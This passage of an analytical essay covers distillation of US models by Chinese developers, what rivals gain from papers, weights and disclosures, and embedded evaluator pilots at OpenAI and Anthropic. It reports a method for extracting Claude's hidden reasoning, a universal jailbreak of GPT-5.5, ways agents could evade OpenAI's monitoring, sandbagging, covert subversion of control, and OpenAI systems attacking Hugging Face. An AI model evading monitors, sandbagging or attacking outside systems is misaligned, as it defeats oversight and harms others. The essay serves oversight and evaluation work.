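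Chinese researchers have described some distillation openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

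People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. According to AsiaOne, an American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the researcher Tian Feng, who called distillation a standard technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation three months later.

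Both sides could be partly right, because the causes overlap. In an invented example, a Chinese model trails the best American one by four months, but would have trailed by seven without distillation and by twelve without the company's own engineering. Distillation saved three months and engineering eight, but the company could not have used Claude's output so well without good engineers. No one has published real figures. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list several other things that Chinese developers get from the United States, including smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff. They still think distillation deserves particular attention, partly because American companies can do something about it.

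### What competitors took from papers and weights

The effect of published methods is easier to trace, and DeepSeek's R1 is the best recent case. DeepSeek released the model's weights in January 2025 with a paper on how it had trained them. It gave its base model problems with checkable answers and used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to reward answers that were right and in the correct format. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The paper also described two approaches that had not worked, rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through many possible next steps, so other developers could avoid working on them for months.

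Four days after the release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley showed the same effect in a model with three billion weights, which learned a number game for less than $30 of computing. A full replication was harder. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and reached only 30% on the AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47% on the same base model. They suspected that the paper had left out important details. After four changes to the method, they reached 50% in half as many training steps, and in March they published everything as *DAPO*. So DeepSeek's omissions delayed a well-funded competitor by about two months at most, and competitors then had a better method than the one DeepSeek had published.

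DeepSeek later put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Competitors still had to pay for their own training, but the paper mainly saved them the research needed to find out that such simple rewards would work. Moonshot made a similar saving on Kimi K2, released in July 2025. The model's design closely followed that of DeepSeek's V3, published seven months earlier, but Moonshot trained it from scratch.

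A company that starts from open weights also avoids the cost of training a model from scratch. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity launched a new version of its Sonar model built on Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released in December. Perplexity did not have to pay for the seven million chip-hours Meta reported using to train that model, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. The same month, 29 days after R1 came out, Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

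The saving can be a smaller part of the total when a company does a lot of further training. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, released Composer 2, which was built on Kimi K2.5, a model Moonshot had released in January. A Cursor employee said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation. Developers can also use licences to keep their largest rivals from benefiting. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires companies to ask for permission if they had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out.

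### Leaks, staff and independent discovery

A developer that publishes nothing still can't keep everything secret. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy that anyone could download. A year later, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early testing.

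Staff take knowledge with them when they leave. Several of the researchers who wrote the GPT-3 paper left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They already knew how to build a large language model. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Some people also take files. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers.

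Competitors can also rediscover withheld methods on their own. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without disclosing its raw reasoning or the details of its training, but said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and, on the same day, Moonshot published Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained by a similar method. The NSA, CISA and FBI date Moonshot's distillation campaign to mid-2025 at the latest, which is not evidence that distillation explains Kimi k1.5. Outsiders took about sixteen years to rediscover the attack on ciphers that IBM had kept secret. The secrecy around o1's training gave OpenAI a lead of a few months, because many well-funded AI companies are working on the same problems and can all see which products succeed.

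| Disclosure | What a competitor saves | How quickly | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers through an API | Writing training examples and grading its own model's answers | Days to weeks | Good for style and instruction-following |
| Raw reasoning | Much of the reinforcement learning for mathematics and code | Hours to days of training, once it has the examples | Good for mid-sized models; no public figures for the strongest |
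| Method papers | Research into which approaches work | Four days for a toy version of R1's training, two months for a larger one | Good, from dated replications |
| Open weights | The whole pre-training run | One to two months to a new product | Good, since companies often name the model they built on |
| Leaks and departing staff | Anything from know-how to the weights themselves | A week to several years | Individual cases only |
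| Failed safety tests, incident reports and audits | Probably little | Unknown | No known measurement |

### Whether safety disclosures help competitors

Nobody appears to have measured what competitors gain when a developer discloses failed safety tests, incident reports or outside audits. A few cases show how these disclosures could help competitors.

Competitors can exploit accounts meant for researchers. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often. Programmes meant partly for researchers therefore did help distillers, but only by giving them ordinary access to Claude. The distillers learned nothing from the research itself, and a developer can reduce this risk by checking who its researchers are. The Llama leak was more damaging because Meta had given researchers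 copies of the weights. Researchers who work on a developer's own servers don't have a copy to pass on.

Test questions are riskier to publish than test results. According to Anthropic, before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, it turned public collections of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and had another American company's leading model solve them so that Zhipu could copy the solutions. Competitors can turn any test with an automatic grader into a training exercise in the same way. A developer whose model fails a test of dangerous abilities can publish the score and a description of the failure, but give the tasks only to vetted testers.

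Incident reports can also reveal techniques. In September Anthropic explained how Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered Claude's hidden reasoning. They saved the encrypted copy, opened a new conversation, and got Claude to turn it back into text. Another company could have learned this method from the report. But two of the most capable distillers already knew it, Anthropic had begun to block it, and Anthropic withheld most of the techniques it had seen. Researchers also learned why Anthropic was restricting its API. The report probably helped other developers protect their models much more than it helped distillers.

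Disclosure can harm a developer without giving its rivals any technical help. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, admits that its model fails on one dangerous request in six, a rival can advertise that figure. Larch may then lose customers even though the rival's model hasn't improved. That is a reason for regulators to require the same disclosure from every developer, but it doesn't make the failure rate a trade secret.

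The two failed approaches described in the R1 paper were a different kind of failure, because competitors could learn from them which ways of making a model more capable to avoid. An outside assessment can contain similar information, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. The company's concern is plausible, but no public evidence shows how much a competitor could have gained from the redacted details.

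Developers could test these concerns for much less than it costs to train a leading model. They could give two teams the same base model, budget and published research, and also give one team a developer's confidential incident reports and failed tests. After three months, they could compare the teams' models on ability and safety tests. If this material improved only the safety scores, competition would be a poor reason for keeping it confidential.

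## Supervised access inside AI companies

A developer can let outsiders study its model closely without giving anyone a copy. It keeps the weights and internal records on its own systems, chooses a few researchers, and controls what they can examine and take away. Toby Shevlane called this structured access in 2022. The Skipjack review panel is an early example. By late 2026, AI companies were letting some evaluators work in their offices, though OpenAI's terms were much narrower than its chief executive had promised.

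### What researchers need from a developer

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what access published safety research had relied on and interviewed AI researchers about their work. They found that too little access often held research back, but that different subjects needed very different kinds of access. The study of chatbots and delusions, for example, needed only a model's text, while searching for a misaligned direction requires a model's activations. Bucknall and Trager recommended research APIs that would give each project only the access it needs.

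That principle limits leaks, but it works less well for an auditor looking for an unknown flaw, who can't tell in advance which tool will reveal it. In AISI's sandbagging game, the auditors were confident that Cedar was safe until they got permission to fine-tune it.

A proposal from January 2026 would give evaluators and developers a common vocabulary for tests of dangerous abilities. At access level 1 (AL1), evaluators get black-box access and minimal information about the model; at AL2, grey-box access and substantial information; and at AL3, white-box access and comprehensive information. That information can include training data, the developer's own test results and details of the safeguards. The proposal treats evaluation time separately from access level. Some outside reviewers have had more than 20 business days, some less than a week before release, and some no access before release.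 With more time, reviewers can design their own tests and fix the ones that don't work.

Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, so that the questions don't end up in its training data (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). This is difficult when they test a model on the developer's servers, because those servers receive every question.

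Deep access over the internet also creates security problems, which Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine for both evaluators and developers. If an interface lets an evaluator read activations, anyone who steals the evaluator's password can read them too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that evaluators who work inside the company can have deeper access under stronger security controls. The company can supply their computers and monitor what leaves the building.

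Every additional person with access is still someone a foreign government could bribe or hack, but companies have to compare that risk with the one they already face. According to a headline on the news site EconoTimes, the Financial Times reported in early December that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to nation-state hackers. If so, a handful of supervised evaluators probably adds little risk.

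### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises three objections to this practice. Companies use models internally long before they release them, so a misaligned model could do damage before any outsider sees it. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

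Even a test of a model's final version can miss its final safeguards. In April 2026 AISI tested GPT-5.5 and needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's refusals on many different requests. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly run the tests it needed to verify this. The public therefore had only OpenAI's report to rely on.

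OpenAI gave more access to its next models, at least to METR. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about important safety claims. This access was probably close to AL2. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

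METR had already tried separating its assessments from product releases, which allows them to cover models that a company never sells. For METR's early 2026 risk report on four companies, each company gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and got the company's approval for the confidential details it wanted to use in the public report.

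The best evidence for going further comes from a test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor the AI agents that work for its staff. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had deep access to the system for three weeks. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. The researchers also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

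No customer could have found that gap through the API, because it concerned what models did during training. A reader of a system card would have learned of it only if OpenAI had noticed it and chosen to mention it. Two people found it in three weeks, and OpenAI could fix it without revealing anything about how it builds models.

### The promise of employee-like access

Over the summer, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that nobody could have caught the problem by testing a final model, because it arose much earlier in development. After details of the attack became public, Anthropic said it would set up a programme of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer's offices and systems. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's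 internal systems.

It was unclear what such access should involve. Nine days later, GovAI recommended that developers start at once and cover at least three subjects: how they monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. It wanted continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate disputes.

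OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors the next day. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles covering four areas of testing. One was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and security researchers routinely allow it. It is harder to justify for a merely embarrassing finding, such as a misleading sentence in a system card.

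OpenAI then fired three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise, NPR reported. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Two of the four, Apollo Research and METR, had already tested OpenAI's models. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for studying how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal computations.

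| Evaluator | Main question | Material it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |
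| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. These questions complement each other because a model could pass every test and still misbehave in use, and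 monitors that read its reasoning would miss the misbehaviour if the reasoning didn't mention it.

METR has a narrower subject, a chosen training run, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within that run. METR can query checkpoints from different points in the run, so if it finds an unwanted behavior, it can work out roughly when the model acquired it. Outsiders could previously do this only with open projects such as Olmo. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another test of the company's monitoring.

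Goodfire's pilot looks more like ordinary contract work, as Mowshowitz observes. Its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A firm with that history is a less convincing judge of OpenAI than one that has never negotiated a sale to it. But Goodfire could fill a gap left by the auditing experiments by publishing how often it finds something in a leading commercial model's activations that was not evident from the model's outputs.

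Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, read raw reasoning, and read a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can also read OpenAI's safety cases, which are its evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. They can request further access, which OpenAI decides whether to grant.

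Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could also use such a veto to keep out a critic. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives, and from there to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

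Transluce can bring some of its own tests, which raises the problem of mutual privacy again. Because it will run them on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, Transluce would be wise to assume that OpenAI can read the questions, and to write new ones for any later assessment.

### What the evaluators can publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings.

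Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week. The engineer may have misremembered, so it is fair to ask for confirmation. But if the engineer is right and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo has to find evidence in the company's records, and OpenAI decides which records Apollo can see. Apollo can at least tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

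Both organisations insisted on the right to describe such constraints, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside assessments. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare a report on OpenAI with one on another company, and could tell whether a narrow agreement had made a clean result almost inevitable.

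Some invented numbers show how much the terms can matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw. Call this p, and let d be the chance that the evaluators would find such a flaw and report it. If the evaluators never raise false alarms, a report that mentions no flaw should change the reader's estimate to

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If the evaluators can examine everything and publish what they find, d might be 80%, and the estimate falls to about 5%. If their agreement covers only half the places where the flaw could show up, d falls to 40% and the estimate is 13%. If they can't publish results about that model, d is zero and the estimate stays at 20% however good their work was, because readers would have seen the same report whether or not the model had the flaw.

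That last case applies to the internal-only model in Transluce's pilot. The restriction protects commercial secrets, since a detailed report on an unreleased model would reveal to competitors what OpenAI will soon be able to sell. But outsiders already know least about internal models, and the argument for embedding evaluators was largely that such models can be dangerous before release. The Safety and Security Committee can still act on the findings, but the public will have to trust it to do so, much as Americans in the 1970s had to trust a Senate committee's classified study of DES.

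OpenAI could loosen this rule without revealing much. It could let evaluators publish a brief conclusion, for instance that the internal model deceived its testers more often than the released one, without the scores or examples. Apollo Research similarly argues for letting a third party review sensitive internals and report only its conclusion.

### Criticism of the pilots

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx considers these conversations important because they reveal what an outsider has overlooked. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team can talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their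 work.

The difference from a real employee's position is easy to see in a small case. An OpenAI researcher who notices a strange gap in a training log can search old messages for an explanation and then ask whoever was on duty. An Apollo evaluator can't search the messages and may need the company's help to speak to that person. Someone who knows that an evaluator is asking about the gap may also be more guarded. (In one respect the evaluators have more freedom than employees, who can't usually publish what they find.)

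Korbak concluded that Altman's promise had been "just an awkward overpromise". Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but he agrees that they don't fulfil the promise. OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House Accord instead of to Altman's promise, and Mowshowitz thinks it may well have met those commitments.

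OpenAI says the access is deep where it matters most. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, wrote that assessors would use some of the most sensitive tools and models available to its researchers. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The spokesperson added that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

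By early December, the largest pilot had run into problems. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

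Apollo and OpenAI may partly be describing different things. Apollo planned two stages of work and two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI could therefore have regarded a narrow first stage as consistent with the agreement. But Meinke was talking about the full scope, and OpenAI had announced access to several models, released and unreleased, for the first stage alone. If Meinke is right, the pilot is now much smaller than OpenAI advertised. Apollo's right to describe its constraints has already proved useful, since the public might otherwise have learned of them only when the report came out, if at all.

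### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic appears to have acted faster on its own pledge. In October it gave METR's researchers what news coverage called employee-level access to its systems, and in early November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR noted that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI with little human help. Anthropic let outsiders investigate one of its most sensitive subjects and publish a conclusion that did not help its standing with people worried about this.

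Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, and OpenAI's terms would allow similar redactions. A company can give evaluators very wide access and still leave readers with little to check, so access and freedom to publish need to be assessed separately. GovAI recommends sustaining such access, but Anthropic has not yet shown that it will, because its arrangement involved only one evaluator and one subject.

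### Access by permission

Even governments can depend on a developer's goodwill for access. Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced evaluators in the world, but news reports in September suggested that it would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A voluntary arrangement can end just when a new model makes it most valuable, and the public may not find out.

Governments can also push companies to give outsiders more access, and the White House Accord seems to have helped do so at OpenAI. But if a company admits evaluators mainly to keep a promise to one government, a change in that government's policy could affect evaluators and researchers in every other country, who would have no say in it.

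Developers are also releasing some models only to approved customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This is a sensible way to keep hacking tools from criminals. But a sociologist or an independent programmer seems unlikely to qualify, even though comparing Fable with Mythos could teach them a lot about whether a refusal comes from the model or from its safeguards.

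The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring outside access. Developers can voluntarily sign its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

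The Code also covers research after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable model versions on the market, to the models' raw reasoning, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. They can't train on the evaluators' questions without permission, which addresses part of the mutual privacy problem. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone and giving the developer time to respond, normally no more than 30 business days.

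These terms resemble the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024 and are better than OpenAI's pilots in some respects. An evaluator who applies under published criteria depends less on personal connections, and the developer has no general right to redact the results. The weak point is the word "adequate", which the Code uses to describe the number of evaluators and much of what they receive. The January proposal was an attempt to fill this gap by matching its access levels to the Code's different standards. The guaranteed access after release also covers only models on the market, so it would not have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring of training.

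### Supervised access compared with public release

For some questions, supervised access has no good substitute. Even if OpenAI released the weights of every model it has trained, outsiders would not learn whether it had monitored the training runs. Competitors also gain far less from a supervised access pilot than from open weights, because evaluators leave with notes and conclusions, while anyone who downloads a model can build a product on it within weeks.

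Evaluators will still take some knowledge with them when they leave. Apollo Research argues that outside groups can build expertise in detecting scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) by working with several developers, which one company's staff can't easily do. Competitors would also value these evaluators as recruits, because they have seen how several leading models are trained. OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods should reduce this risk, but few good researchers will want the work if the rules are too strict.

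The biggest drawback is that so few people can take part. Four organisations have places at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose them. Nadaf, Haseeb and Tahir could study open models without first convincing a developer that their projects were worthwhile. The discovery of emergent misalignment is an even better example, because before Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, hardly anyone would have included its answers about ruling the world in an assessment.

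Dependence on the developer is a subtler problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes to return in 2027 with better access, and OpenAI will decide whether it can. An evaluator in that position has a reason to phrase a harsh finding gently, even if nobody asks it to. Meinke's public complaint shows that evaluators don't always soften their criticism. They could speak up more easily if a regulator or an independent body, rather than the company, decided who could return.

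Outside researchers also cannot repeat work done under supervised access. Rao and colleagues could correct earlier claims about emergent misalignment because they had their own copy of an open model. If METR makes a mistake in its study of OpenAI's largest training run, readers will not be able to find it. METR's staff could make the mistake in good faith, and OpenAI's staff might miss it or be content with the result.

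OpenAI could reduce this problem by keeping the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and letting a second team, chosen by someone else, analyse them a year later. By then the model would be old enough that competitors would gain little from the details. The evaluators could meanwhile publish their methods and try them on Olmo 3, where anyone can check how often the methods raise false alarms.
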